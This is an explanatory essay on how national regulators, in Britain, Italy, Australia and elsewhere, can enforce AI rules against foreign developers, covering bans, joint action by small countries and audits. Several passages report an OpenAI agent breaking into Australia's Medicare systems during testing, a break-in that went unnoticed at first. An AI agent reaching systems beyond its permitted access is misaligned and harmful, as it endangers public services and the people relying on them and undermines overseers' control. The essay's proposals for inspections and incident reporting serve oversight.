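Several regulators oversee AI in Britain, each under its own law. Suppose a software system rejects a disabled man for a job. He can complain to the Information Commissioner about the use of his data. If he thinks the system discriminated against him, he can take the employer to an employment tribunal. The Equality and Human Rights Commission can investigate a wider pattern but takes up few individual cases. None of these bodies is responsible for checking the underlying model. The Human Rights Act binds public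 authorities, so it would usually give him no direct claim against a private employer.

A single regulator could give him one place to complain and could see that fifty employers had bought the same faulty system. It would also have an unusual advantage with Google DeepMind, a frontier developer, because the company has its headquarters in London.

A new body takes years to hire people and learn its job, and moving staff into it could weaken regulators that already know how banks or hospitals work. It would also have to supervise the government that appoints its head and funds it, which is a serious concern after Robodebt. A regulator that could order changes at a private employer but only write letters to a welfare ministry would miss some of the cases that matter most for rights. The committee's call is a recommendation, and Parliament would still have to pass a bill.

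### Where a regulator's power stops

A law can apply to a company that the regulator has no practical way to punish. Italy's data-protection authority has dealt with one company that cooperated and another that denied the law applied. In March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy. The company restored service about four weeks later, after adding privacy information, an age check for users there and a way for people across Europe to object to the use of their data for training. In January 2025 the authority questioned the Chinese company DeepSeek, which replied that it did not operate in Italy and was not subject to European law. The authority ordered a block, but DeepSeek had released its models for anyone to download, and no order to the company could recall those copies.

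The clinic's regulator has a further problem, because the gang that attacked the clinic used the model in another country. Blocking the model at home would have taken it away from local nurses and technicians without cutting off the criminals. Similarly, an Australian ban on ChatGPT the month before would have made no difference, because OpenAI's agent reached Medicare from outside the country. In both cases, a ban helps only if the threat of it makes the company change its behaviour everywhere.

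Regulators also depend on developers to find out what happened. After the break-ins, OpenAI searched about 50 petabytes of records for other incidents, using around 7,000 specialised processors at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age. It had warned over 100 organisations. A regulator with a yearly budget of $20 million would spend all of it on such a search within 40 days, even if it had the data. It can order a search by the company, set the method and check a sample, but it needs staff who can judge the method. The Australian Computer Society has asked where those people are in the plan for the new regulator.

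Political pressure also limits what national regulators can do. According to TimesLIVE, the Trump administration has objected to Australia's social media ban for children under 16 and to its plan to let users opt out of algorithms. Henry Fraser, who studies technology law in Queensland, thought the Australian government either expected no American backlash over AI rules or had decided that public worry at home mattered more. A government that relies on American trade or military support may decide differently. Inside the United States, President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court.

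Countries can protect themselves in some ways without a foreign company's cooperation. Kwon called the Medicare break-in "not super-sophisticated" and advised Australian organisations to invest more in securing their websites. This suited OpenAI, but he was right that someone with worse intentions could have used the same flaw. Australia's national audit office (ANAO) found that 82% of the central government bodies it covered said they had a plan for responding to cyber incidents, and 71% said they met a middling standard for backups. The bodies assessed themselves, so the real figures may be lower. After the break-in, the government ordered departments to review the security of their outdated systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026).

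Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the time between the discovery of a flaw and its first use in an attack had shrunk from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics. If that is roughly right, a 72-hour deadline helps officials investigate an incident but may come too late to protect another hospital that uses the same software.

### Acting together

Small countries can increase their leverage by making the same demand. Suppose a developer earns €2 million a year in profit in each of 30 small countries, and complying with a strict safety law would cost it €40 million a year, however many countries adopt the law. If one country passes the law alone, the developer leaves. If all 30 do, leaving would cost it €60 million a year, so it stays and complies. The arrangement fails if 11 countries drop out, because the developer earns only €38 million a year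 in the other 19, and each government will be tempted to leave the regulating to the others.

Small countries are better placed when a large market has already acted. Once a developer has paid to meet the EU's rules, extending the same safeguards to Kenya or Peru may cost very little. A small country could then require what the EU requires and ask for copies of the same documents, but it would have to accept rules it had no part in writing.

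Besides access to customers, a government can offer or refuse permission to build data centres. TimesLIVE reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had partnerships with proposed Australian data centres that were still awaiting official clearance when the Medicare news broke. Planners could weigh a company's safety record before approving such projects. A country without cheap power or good connections can't bargain this way, and a government that badly wants the investment may prefer not to.

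Sharing test results would help most with the shortage of experts. Thirty countries could jointly fund one team to test frontier models for hacking ability, or rely on an institute such as Britain's, instead of each building their own. Each country could then use its own legal powers to act on the findings. Governments would have to agree in advance who may see the results, because a developer may refuse to share an unreleased model if thirty regulators will read the report. A law could overcome such a refusal by making disclosure of a summary a condition of sale.

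None of these methods replaces action by the country where the developer is based. Other governments can only penalise a company for behaving badly towards their people, though Italy's experience with ChatGPT suggests that this is sometimes enough.

### What an enforcement record should contain

Reading more statutes will not show whether national regulators protect people from systems built abroad. The Commission has had its full powers over general-purpose models for only a few months, New York's law has yet to take effect and Australia's does not exist. For each case in which a regulator acts against a foreign developer, it would help to know:

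- how the regulator learned of the problem, and whether the company, an employee, a researcher or a victim told it;
- what it demanded, and how many days passed before the company complied, refused or left the market;
- what changed in the product, and whether the change applied only in that country or everywhere;
- whether a second test found that the danger had fallen;
- what the people affected received, including those who were neither citizens nor customers.

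The most useful comparison would be between markets of different sizes. If the European Commission and a regulator in a country of five million people ask the same developer for the same document, and only the Commission gets it, market size is the obstacle and joint enforcement is the remedy. If neither gets it, the law or the technical staff may be at fault. If both get it, that would be evidence against the claim that small states are helpless.

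The number of fines a regulator imposes would be a misleading measure of how well it enforces its rules. It might impose few because companies obey it, or because it never checks. Random inspections, like tax audits of returns that show nothing suspicious, would help to distinguish the two. An inspector could pick a week of a developer's agent tests at random and search it for break-ins that the company had not reported. If OpenAI had faced such inspections in July 2026, an inspector who picked the right week might have found the Medicare break-in before the company did.
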